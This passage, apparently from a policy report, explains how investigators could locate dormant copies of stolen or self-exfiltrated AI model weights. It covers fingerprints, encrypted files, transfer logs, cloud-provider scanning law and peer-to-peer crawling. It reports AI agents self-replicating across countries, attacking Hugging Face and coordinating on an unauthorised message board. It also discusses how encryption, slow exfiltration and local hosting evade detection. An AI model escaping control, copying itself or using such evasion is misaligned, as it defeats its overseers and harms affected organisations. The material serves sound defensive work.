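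A second test on the 205 candidates removes most of the false alarms. If it wrongly matches 1 unrelated model in 1,000, the expected number of false alarms falls from 200 to 0.2. This assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. HuRef and AWM both examine the attention tables, so an unrelated model that matches under one may well match under the other. Zhu and colleagues' test examines neurons in a different part of the model, so it is a better test to combine with AWM. Requiring two matches also increases the number of missed copies. If each test independently finds 95% of copies, about 90% will match under both.

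Nobody has shown that AWM's false-match rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. AWM made no errors on 90 unrelated pairs, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3.3%, which would mean 66,000 false alarms in this sweep. The pairs also came from only 20 models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent comparisons. The wide gap between the scores suggests that the real rate is far lower than 3.3%, but confirming 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error.

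Exact p-values largely avoid this difficulty. If searchers accept a match only when the p-value is below 1 in 10 billion, they should expect 0.0002 false alarms from 2 million models. All 69 related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' study would still pass easily. The guarantee depends on how the developer trained the original model and does not require trusting whoever supplied the suspect file. Searchers can therefore use the exact test first on files with the same architecture, then use AWM or the robust version to look for copies that someone has pruned or reordered.

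The amount of computing needed is manageable. At 30 seconds each, 2 million AWM comparisons would take one GPU almost two years, or 100 GPUs a week. Reading the files would take extra time, but AWM needs only the embeddings and the query and key tables. The query and key tables hold just over 15% of the weights in Llama 2 7B, according to *SELF* (2025), which describes another fingerprint based on them. REEF needs a machine that can load and run each suspect model, so it suits a shortlist better than a full sweep.

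Some correct matches will not be stolen copies. Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish a model's descendant from its sibling, so a secret model built on a published one will also match the published model's other descendants, as happens with hashes of single layers. The searchers then have to check whether a file is closer to the secret model or to the public one. If the developer started the secret model from new random numbers and published no relatives of it, any true match descends from the leak.

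### Attempts to remove a fingerprint

Researchers have also tried to remove fingerprints deliberately. In the HuRef experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained a model to move its weights away from the original's, and its performance fell towards random guessing. Zhang and colleagues tried the same with activations, and the model became unusable. Zhu and colleagues retrained each of a model's 32 feed-forward layers from scratch, one at a time, and their robust test still recognised the model every time.

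These results suggest that a thief cannot easily remove a fingerprint without damaging the model's abilities. But the designers of each fingerprint ran these attacks themselves, and outsiders may find weaknesses they missed. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found disguises that defeat HuRef and leave the model working. Searchers who expect a capable opponent should therefore use several fingerprints that depend on different parts of the model.

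### Copies and successors that fingerprints miss

All of these methods need either readable weights or a running model, so they don't work on an encrypted file. An incomplete file can be enough to identify a model. Zhu and colleagues matched individual layers of Llama 3.2 3B to the Llama 3.1 8B layers that Meta had pruned to produce them. The same approach might recognise one part of a model split across several devices, if that part contains whole layers.

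Distillation is a more basic limit on recognising copies. It trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the original's outputs. The student can start from its own random weights and have a different architecture, so its final weights need not resemble the original's. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent, and a fingerprint based on weights should not match it.

Activations might preserve a trace of distillation, but the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested a model built from Llama 2 that had learned to imitate the output probabilities of two other models. Its REEF scores against those two were 0.67 and 0.62, well above the average for unrelated models in the same study. In the AWM tests, however, many unrelated pairs had REEF scores over 0.8.

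A student model trained on the rogue AI's outputs is a new model rather than a copy, but it could still be dangerous if it has learned enough of the rogue AI's behaviour. Investigators would have to run the student to find out. Training a student requires someone to run the original long enough to generate the training material, so a copy cannot produce one while it stays dormant.

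## What can be found when a copy is encrypted?

A scan can show that a well-encrypted file holds no readable weights, but it can't distinguish a stolen model from an encrypted backup of someone's photographs. Searchers then have to rely on other evidence, such as transfer logs, bills, and keys recovered from captured agents. This evidence can help them estimate the maximum number of copies that left the developer and choose which machines to examine, but it rarely proves what an unreadable file contains.

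### What encryption does to the bytes

An encryption program scrambles a file using a secret key, typically a number 128 or 256 bits long. If the encryption is good, nobody without the key can tell the result from random bytes. Encrypting the same weights with two different keys gives two files with nothing recognisable in common, so the developer cannot list their hashes in advance. Encryption also makes the header unreadable and fingerprints useless.

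A storage company can scan an encrypted copy only if it has the key. Many storage companies encrypt customers' files with keys they manage themselves, which protects the data if someone steals a disk but still lets the companies scan the files.

Encryption also limits the copy's use to people or programs that can obtain the key, because in practice a machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

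### Why readable weights look different

Most recent language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent, and seven bits give a fraction:

value = (−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup> × 1.fraction

The exponent sets the number's rough size, and the fraction makes it more precise. For example, 0.0137 and 0.0142 both have the exponent 120, as does every other number from about 0.0078 up to 0.0156.

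Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so a few exponents cover most of them. In a bell curve whose standard deviation is a power of two, about 30% of the values lie between half and one standard deviation from zero, 27% between one and two, and 19% between a quarter and a half. Each of these ranges has its own exponent, so three exponents cover 76% of the values. Real models come close to this. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights in models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and the seven most common covered over 95%.

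Entropy measures how much information such a set of values carries:

H = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the data with the value x. If all 256 possible exponents were equally common, the entropy would be 8 bits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 bits for several language models, in which only around 40 of the 256 exponents occurred. The sign and fraction were close to random. A 16-bit weight therefore carries about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits of information, and a perfect lossless compressor could shrink the file to about 66% of its size.

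*NeuralZip* (2026) hypothesises that the pattern is caused by the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. But *LCT* (2026) calculates that numbers drawn at random from a bell curve carry 10.46 bits each in BF16, almost the same as real weights, so the bell shape alone accounts for nearly all of the saving.

DFloat11, a compression format by Zhang, Sui and colleagues, gives shorter codes to the more common exponents. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B from 141.11 GB to 96.14 GB, 68% of its original size, and the original weights can be restored exactly. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method on many kinds of model. The table gives their results, with an encrypted file added for comparison.

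| File | Size after lossless compression |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 16-bit (BF16) | 66% |
| OLMo, 32-bit | 83% |
| Some models quantised with GPTQ or AWQ | 85–91% |
| Some quantised GGUF models | about 100% |
| Any well-encrypted file | about 100% |

An encrypted file does not shrink when compressed, because every byte value is about equally common and the bytes follow no pattern that a compressor could use. How much unencrypted weights shrink depends on the compressor. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that the general-purpose compressor Zstd reduced Llama 3.1 to only 78% of its original size, while LZ4 and Snappy, which look for repeated sequences of bytes, saved nothing.

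A scan can detect this difference by counting the exponents in a small sample, without compressing whole files. A 1 MB sample holds 524,288 16-bit numbers. In an encrypted file, each of the 256 possible exponents would occur about 2,048 times in the sample, while in readable BF16 weights more than 200 would probably never occur. This test can find raw weights even if the file has lost its header.

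Random-looking data is weak evidence of an encrypted model, because video, photographs and compressed archives also look nearly random. So do some unencrypted quantised models, although those stored as GGUF files normally have a readable header. Companies also encrypt huge amounts of ordinary data. Searchers should record an unreadable file as unexamined, because finding no match in it does not show that it is harmless.

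### How transfer records limit the number of copies

To steal a secret model over a network, someone has to move a large amount of data out of the developer's servers. Routers and firewalls can log the time, destination and number of bytes of each connection, even when they can't read the data. The developer can add up the outgoing traffic and subtract everything it can explain. If U is the unexplained amount and S is the size of one copy, the number of complete copies that left directly is at most

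N = ⌊U / S⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 300 GB left unexplained. At most two full 140 GB copies could have left, because a third would bring the total to 420 GB.

However, the result depends on the form in which the weights travelled.

| Form of a 70-billion-parameter model | Size | Most copies in 300 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 140 GB | 2 |
| 16-bit, losslessly compressed | 95 GB | 3 |
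| 4-bit | 35 GB | 8 |

For a safe upper limit, the developer should use the size of the smallest version that would still be dangerous. The method gives stronger results for larger models. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 2.5 TB even at 4 bits per parameter, so 300 GB of unexplained traffic could not contain a complete copy.

The limit does not include copies that recipients made later. When Palisade's agent copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India, the Canadian machine sent only the first copy. Investigators starting there would need outgoing records from three machines in three countries to reach the copy in India. If one of the three kept no records, they could not trace the copies past that machine. The developer's logs are still valuable because they give investigators a short list of first destinations.

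Explaining the rest of the traffic can be difficult. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies serving models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. If a company sends out 500 GB a day, a 300 GB copy is only 2% of a month's outgoing traffic, so the company has to account for that traffic with an error of less than 2% to detect the copy.

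Rinberg and colleagues developed a check for this kind of traffic. A separate, trusted server recomputes the model's answers and measures how far the actual answers differ from them. Some differences are innocent, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling out data. The researchers estimate that, with the check in place, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Large, fast transfers are still easier to detect than slow ones, but a very slow theft may finish only after the model has lost its value.

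The calculation also fails if the logs have gaps. For example, they never record a drive that someone carries out of the building. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, makes the general point that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean nothing left. The developer can therefore state a maximum only for the connections and dates that its records cover completely.

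### Would anyone notice the transfer?

Some security experts doubt that a model could spread far unnoticed. Futurism quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, on "how much noise it would make to send 100GB through an enterprise network". Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made a similar argument about moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network.

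The argument is convincing for a very large model in a company that watches its network, but weaker for smaller models. The 27-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues ran on a single GPU takes about 54 GB at 16 bits, 37 GB after lossless compression and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's replication test takes about 4 GB at 4 bits. O'Reilly's objection also depends on "even a medium level of monitoring", which many homes and small businesses don't have.

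If the network logged a 100 GB transfer, investigators can find the record months later, even if nobody noticed the transfer at the time. If a 95 GB encrypted file appeared on the receiving machine just as the transfer ended, its size and date would give them strong reason to suspect that it contained the weights, but they would need the key to confirm it.

### What captured agents leave behind

An agent that moves or encrypts files may leave commands, addresses, passwords and keys in its own records. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much investigators can recover from such records. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents carried out the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which later reconstructed their activity. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical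 Report*, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings.

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agent took over four and a half days. Investigators took the actions from logs on a machine the agent had used and matched them with Hugging Face's own records, according to the company's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the agent's encrypted material. A simple scan of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they reproduced the agent's key, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

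Investigators looking for weights could likewise decrypt a suspicious file if a captured agent's files contain its key, then compare the decrypted file's hash with the developer's list. But the Hugging Face investigators had the agent's logs to work from. Investigators who found only a strongly encrypted file, with no trace of its key, would not be able to decrypt it.

One set of records can also mislead investigators about how many agents were involved. Investigators initially believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent AI evaluator, later put the number at roughly 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A cleanup based on the first estimate would have left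 most of the agents' records unread.

### Bills, accounts and public traces

An encrypted copy still takes up storage space, so a company can check its storage bills for an unexplained increase and its purchase records for drives that nobody can account for. Login records may show who created a storage account, when, and from what network address. Investigators usually need the provider's cooperation or a legal order to see another customer's records.

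A running agent is easier to spot from bills than a dormant copy. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a very active agent using a commercial model might produce 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. A stored file adds only a storage charge, or nothing if it sits on a hacked machine with free space.

One study examines how well open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts, then rated 12 kinds of trace. The table shows the six most relevant to a cleanup.

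| Trace | How feasible it is to detect | Value if found |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report an AI misbehaving | High | High |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Traffic to companies that run models | Medium | High |
| Recognisable habits in how agents set up machines | Medium | Medium |
| Unexpected connections or replication between machines | Low, or high with regulatory access | High |

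People may learn about a rogue agent from transcripts and incident reports, but these seldom show where its files are. The sources in the last row are the most useful for locating copies. They include records of which machines a web address has pointed to and public logs of security certificates issued to websites. These can remain available after an agent has stopped, so investigators may be able to use them to find a machine that still holds its weights.

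One interviewee called monitoring traffic to companies that run models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". This works for an agent that queries a commercial model, but a rogue AI running on its own weights doesn't need to contact those companies. Another interviewee was sceptical of automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, which security teams have tried for years with little success. The ratings are expert judgements, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed rogue AI to test them on.

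The study also found that outsiders can see less of an AI system when more of it runs on local machines rather than in the cloud. A cloud-hosted agent generates detailed logs and bills, but mostly the provider and its customer can see them. A hybrid agent, which acts on a local machine but sends its queries to a model in the cloud, produces network traffic that outsiders can in principle observe. An agent that runs entirely on its operator's own hardware leaves "close to zero" external traces, and no outside company holds billing records that investigators could request.

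A dormant copy on such hardware is even harder to detect, and the best evidence may be the sender's record of the original transfer, if it still exists. Bollinger and colleagues found that the technical literature describes which traces AI systems can produce but not how long those traces last before someone deletes them. A developer that wants to count possible copies years after a theft therefore has to decide in advance to keep its transfer logs that long.

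## What can cloud and hosting companies be asked or ordered to search?

Companies own much of the storage that a search would have to cover, but they can read only some of it. In the United States, a provider may generally compare the files it can read with a developer's hash list if its terms of service allow this. Neither US nor EU law specifically requires providers to look for stolen weights. A court can order a provider to hand over the files in a particular account, but investigators first need evidence that points to that account.

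### What a provider can read

A provider's view of a file depends on where the customer put it and who holds the encryption key.

| Where the copy is | What the provider can read | How it could look for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Public download page | The whole file | Hash every file, as outsiders also can |
| Private storage, provider's key | The whole file | Hash every file or look up stored checksums |
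| Private storage, customer's key | Usually only the name, size and dates | Compare sizes |
| Rented server | The disk, unless the customer has encrypted it | Copy the disk and read its file system |
| Rented server with confidential computing | The same, but not the memory | The same |

Customers can use their own encryption keys in several ways. Some keep the key in the provider's key service, which uses it only on the customer's instructions, but the provider could technically still decrypt the file. Others send the key with each request or encrypt the file before uploading it, so the provider keeps no key that could open it. Encryption usually adds few bytes, so an unusual file size can still be a clue to what the file contains.

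The provider of a rented server sees the disk as blocks of data rather than a list of files, so to search it, the company has to copy the disk and interpret the file system. Amazon's GuardDuty does this to look for malware when a customer switches the feature on, which shows that the method works, but companies don't normally do it unless the customer asks. A firm that rents out whole physical machines may have no login to them, and in some data centres the customers own the drives.

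Confidential computing encrypts a machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so even the provider's administrators cannot read it. This alone does not hide a dormant copy, which is stored on disk and not in memory. But a customer can also encrypt the disk and have its key released only to a machine running this way, and then nobody at the provider can decrypt the disk.

A provider that cannot read a customer's files still has the customer's account, billing and traffic records. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the companies holding such records are not the ones that monitor AI for safety risks, and recommend formal data-sharing arrangements between the two groups.

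### How companies scan for child-abuse images

Companies already search private files on a large scale for known images of child sexual abuse. In the United States, the main shared hash list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keeps a similar list and added 317,101 images and videos to it in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

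Google also keeps its own list of hashes, as the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). A trained reviewer opens a suspicious file and decides whether it shows apparent abuse. If it does, Google's software computes and stores a hash of it, then compares new uploads with the stored hashes. Google reports any match to NCMEC, sometimes without anyone opening the new file. This method finds very similar images as well as exact copies, whereas a SHA-256 hash matches only exact copies.

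US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but not to look for it, so participation is uneven. In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 21.3 million reports, nearly all from companies, containing 61.8 million files. Just over 300 of the more than 2,000 registered companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total. End-to-end encrypted services cannot check what their customers send against known files, because only the sender and recipient have the keys. In 2022 Apple dropped a plan to check photos as they were uploaded to iCloud. A voluntary search for weights would probably follow the same pattern, with good coverage at a few very large companies and little elsewhere.

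The Lowers case also shows how long police can take to act on a match. A user uploaded 156 matching files to Google Drive on 20 September 2019, and Google reported them three days later. NCMEC sent the report to the wrong county in Virginia, where nobody read it for months. Investigators first interviewed the suspect 14 months after the upload. In a search for weights, the provider could block the file the day it found the match. But the account's login and transfer records might lead to further copies, and those records may be gone if nobody asks for them within weeks.

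### Sharing hashes between competitors

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist material. A member that finds a propaganda video can add the video's hash without sharing the video. The other members check their own services for matches and decide under their own rules whether to remove them.

GIFCT also alerts members when an attack is producing new material. It did so 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), up from seven in 2024. A developer that discovered a theft would need a similar system, because it would have to reach many providers on the same day. Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including the code-hosting site GitHub and Anthropic, so some companies that a search for weights would involve already exchange hashes through it. But GIFCT covers terrorism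 and violent extremism, so a stolen model would need a new agreement.

Shared hash lists spread errors as well as correct matches. The *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes GIFCT's work with START, a terrorism research consortium, on recommendations to make the database more accurate and transparent.

### How weight files differ from images

A reviewer can see what an abuse image shows, and possessing one is a crime in most countries, but nobody can tell by looking at a weight file that it was stolen. The provider therefore has to trust whoever supplied the hash. A developer could, by mistake or on purpose, list a competitor's model or one that a customer was entitled to hold. An independent body could reduce this risk by hashing the developer's original itself before approving the entry, much as NCMEC's analysts check images.

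Abuse images also circulate, and each new appearance gives someone another chance to notice them. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child had turned up more than 1.4 million times. But a secret model may exist in only a few private accounts where no other user will see it, so companies are unlikely to learn of it from public complaints.

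Few customers store files of several terabytes, and a provider can use file length to choose which ones to read. This makes file size less of an obstacle, although each of these files takes far longer to read than a photograph.

The hash list may need protection, even though it does not reveal the weights. A thief who obtained it could check whether it included a particular copy and then alter any file that matched. The list would also show how many checkpoints the developer had saved and, if it included file lengths, how large they were. The developer could instead keep the list and ask providers to send hashes of their customers' large files. That would protect the list but tell the developer which customers held known public files. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two parties learn only which entries their lists share, but running it over a large cloud's files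 would require extra computing.

### Voluntary scanning in the United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into stored messages and files, but exempts access authorised by the company running the service. It is stricter about disclosure, and bars a provider from revealing the contents of a customer's files except in listed circumstances. One exception covers reports to NCMEC, but there is no equivalent for weights, so a provider that found a match would have to rely on a broader exception, such as protecting its own rights or property, or telling the authorities about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A provider may give a customer's name and account records to a private company such as the developer, but needs legal process or an exception before giving them to the government.

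The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs To Rout Out* (2025) explains that a federal appeals court applied this rule to the messaging app Kik's review of a user's account. But if the FBI asked a cloud company to check every account against a hash list, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and the scan as a government search. A request from the AI's developer carries less of this risk, as long as officials aren't directing it.

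Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file after a match. In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit allowed an officer to open a matching file without one because a Google employee had already viewed an identical file. The test is whether there is "virtual certainty" that opening the file will reveal nothing else significant. *CA11*, a legal blog's summary of the ruling, places the Fifth and Sixth Circuits on the same side and the Second, Fourth and Ninth on the other. In the Lowers case, the Fourth Circuit compared cloud storage to a filing cabinet and held that police need a warrant to open files there, even though Google's terms allow the company to scan them.

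A SHA-256 match on a weight file should satisfy the Eleventh Circuit's test more easily than an image match does. A fingerprint match would be much weaker evidence, since it shows only that two models are related and may be a false alarm. The courts' disagreement would probably not hinder a search for weights much, because even the Second Circuit, which requires a warrant, wrote in 2024 that a hash match "may well have established probable cause" for one.

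### What a US court can order

Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can issue a warrant for the contents of an account, and investigators can require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply. The application must describe what they want to search and show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, so getting a warrant for the cloud account of a person who stole the weights is straightforward. Criminal laws apply to people and companies, and no court has decided how to treat a model that copies itself without human instruction. Investigators might still cite a hacked server or fraudulent payments, but they would have to connect these to someone's offence.

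An order to search all customers' accounts for one hash would be a "reverse" warrant, which starts with evidence and works back to unknown people. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, police had obtained from Google the locations of phones near a robbery. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the majority's examples of things users reasonably regard as their own included documents and photographs stored on a company's servers. A hash search reveals less about an innocent customer than a location history does, because nearly every account produces no match. But until courts rule on reverse warrants, investigators cannot rely on getting one that covers all of a cloud company's accounts.

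Investigators can use Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure to search some machines that no cloud company can search. Since 2016 the rule has let judges authorise remote searches outside their own districts if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. Courts have used this power to let the FBI delete malware from hacked machines. The rule is better suited to a rogue AI that has spread by hacking than to one that rents servers. The FBI has to know which machines to contact, and the rule gives it no authority over computers abroad.

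The developer can also go to court. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can, in extraordinary circumstances, order officers to seize stolen trade secrets without warning the holder. The application must identify the property to be seized and, as far as is reasonable, its location, so such an order helps once someone has found a copy.

### What EU law allows

The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store, but narrower orders may be lawful. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could order a host to remove posts identical to one the court had already found illegal, no matter who posted them. By the same reasoning, a court might order a provider to remove byte-for-byte copies of a stolen weight file. The case concerned an insulting post on a social network, so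 it is uncertain whether judges would extend the ruling to private storage.

The EU's scanning exemption for child-abuse material would not cover a search for weights. According to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*, it lets messaging, webmail and internet telephony services look for such material despite EU privacy rules. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. Ministers reinstated it in July, until 3 April 2028, without extending it to end-to-end encrypted services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. The regulation's full title, in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), limits its purpose to combating online child sexual abuse. A provider would need a justification under general data protection law to scan ordinary cloud storage for weights.

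A permanent law would also cover hosting companies. Under the European Commission's original proposal, a detection order could make a provider scan for child-abuse material for up to 24 months, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. Governments and the European Parliament have argued about the proposal since 2022. In autumn 2026, negotiators largely agreed that a new EU centre could search publicly accessible cloud storage, but did not agree on whether providers should have to scan private content, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a report from the German news site netzpolitik.org. Even if negotiators settle this, legislators would have to pass a separate law for weights.

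European investigators who already know the account can get its data faster under the EU's e-evidence regulation. Since August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a provider in another to produce data within 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency.

### Customer identity and incident reports

A match is more useful if the provider knows who rented the storage. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. The rule would create records that investigators could request, but it would not give anyone the power to search stored files. An AI agent using a stolen account could also avoid the identity check, because the account's real owner would already have passed it.

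Authorities could learn that a search is necessary from incident reports required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt therefore has no duty to report it under that provision, even though there may be only one or two copies to find at that point. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

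The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice under the Act, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious security breaches and lists a model exfiltrating weights itself as an example. These duties fall on the developer. They do not authorise officials to search a hosting company's storage, nor do they require the company to search it.

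### The privacy objection

Scanning private storage means examining the files of very many people whom nobody suspects. More than 800 scientists and researchers signed an open letter about the EU's plans for detecting child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). They argued that current systems cannot reliably detect this material among hundreds of millions of users and produce too many false positives and false negatives. Birgit Sippel, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the legislation, replied that scans would be proportionate if they were limited to material that had already been identified and hashed, or that users and trusted organisations had flagged.

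Sippel's reply is stronger for weights than for images. Exact hashes almost never match the wrong file, and a scan that checks only for a few thousand hashes reveals only that a customer's other files are not on the list. The provider can also skip photographs, messages and nearly everything else people consider private, because those files are far too small to be model weights.

The reply does not cover fingerprints, because to compute one the provider must open every stored model and analyse its weights, which may be another company's most valuable secret. Nor does it settle who controls the list. The same software would find any file whose hash someone added, such as a leaked government document, and the provider could not tell from the hash what the file was. An independent audit of the list and a fixed end date for the scan would limit this danger. Without them, the objection is a good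 reason for a provider to refuse the scan.

### Providers that won't or can't help

Some hosting firms advertise that they ignore complaints. Others are resellers, so the company that owns the machine may know only the reseller's name. Investigators can pressure the network companies that connect such a host to the internet, but those companies cannot delete the host's files. Cloudflare, for example, handles complaints about content stored on its network differently from complaints about content that only passes through.

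Material can also move to more tolerant places. The IWF acted on 310,437 web addresses in 2025 and traced 63% to hosts in the EU, with a large share in a few countries, including Bulgaria and the Netherlands. Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted* links this concentration partly to sites moving between hosts and to uneven removal speeds. If EU hosts differ this much over child abuse material, which is illegal throughout the EU, they are likely to differ more over a file whose legal status is unclear.

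The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to comply with a valid warrant even if they store the data abroad. With foreign companies, investigators usually depend on mutual legal assistance, which can take months. In the meantime, members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to preserve data quickly. Of the four countries in Palisade's replication test, Canada, the United States and Finland are members, but India is not. Russia and China are not members either.

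*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American officials might handle a crisis of this kind. RAND is a US policy research organisation. The two-hour exercise was run four times, with 50 participants in total. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, the players faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

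The participants' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first days could have ruined the cooperation they needed later. Some measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense in either case.

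The participants wanted to know where the AI came from and whether an attack was deliberate. Weight fingerprints could answer part of this by showing which model the agents were running, but they would not show who had started it or why. The participants also recognised that the government would see little of the AI's behaviour without information from the owners of the affected networks.

Smith and colleagues recorded what participants asked for in four runs of an imagined emergency, which is weak evidence of what would work. No Chinese officials took part, and the exercise did not include a search for dormant copies. Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed, but participants in all four runs called international cooperation vital and wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. To search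 for copies in China, American officials would have to use that channel to pass on hashes of a secret American model, then rely on Chinese companies to run the scan and report the results truthfully.

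## Can peer-to-peer networks be watched, and can a file be removed from them?

In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers pass files to one another without a central server, so no hosting provider can scan the files or delete them. However, a computer that shares a file with strangers has to advertise it, and investigators can read these advertisements and often list within minutes the internet addresses offering a known file. Removing the file is much harder, because every finished download is an independent copy.

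### How BitTorrent finds a file

To share weights through BitTorrent, a person runs a program that cuts the files into pieces and hashes each piece. The program puts these hashes in an info dictionary, along with the file names, file lengths and piece size, and then hashes the dictionary. The resulting hash, called the infohash, identifies the torrent, the set of files being shared. A magnet link contains little more than the infohash, so it is short enough to post on a website or send in a message.

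A downloader then needs the addresses of peers, the computers that are downloading or sharing the torrent. Peers with a complete copy are seeders. BitTorrent programs originally got these addresses from central servers called trackers. When copyright owners put legal pressure on the trackers, developers added a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory that users' own computers store between them. Loewenstern and Norberg (2008), in *DHT Protocol*, describe how the main one works:

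1. Each computer in the directory, called a node, chooses a random 160-bit ID. Infohashes have the same length, so a program can calculate the distance between a node and an infohash. It compares them bit by bit, writes 1 wherever they differ, and reads the result as a number. With 4-bit codes, 1011 is at distance 2 from 1001 and at distance 8 from 0011.
2. The downloader's program sends the infohash to the closest nodes it knows. A node that has addresses for that infohash returns them. Any other node returns the eight nodes in its own list that are closest to the infohash.
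3. The program queries those nodes and repeats the process until it can find none closer. If each round matches at least one more bit, a search among 20 million nodes takes at most about 24 rounds.
4. The program announces its own address to the closest nodes, so that later downloaders can find it.
5. It connects to the peers, downloads pieces from them and checks each piece against its hash.

An announcement must include a code that the node recently sent to the same address, which stops a computer from registering another computer's address. Announcements also expire. *Peer Database*, the documentation for the BitTorrent program Tixati, gives them a lifetime of 25 minutes and recommends renewing them every 20 minutes.

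### Listing the computers that share a torrent

A crawler looks up an infohash in the same way but records the addresses instead of downloading the file. In *I Know Where You are and What You are Sharing* (2011), researchers located the nodes responsible for 50,000 popular files and collected the sharers' addresses from them every hour. In *An Analysis of BitTorrent Cross-Swarm Peer Participation and Geolocational Distribution* (2014), a crawler queried each swarm (the group of peers sharing one torrent) until it found no new addresses, then started again. Each round took two minutes on average.

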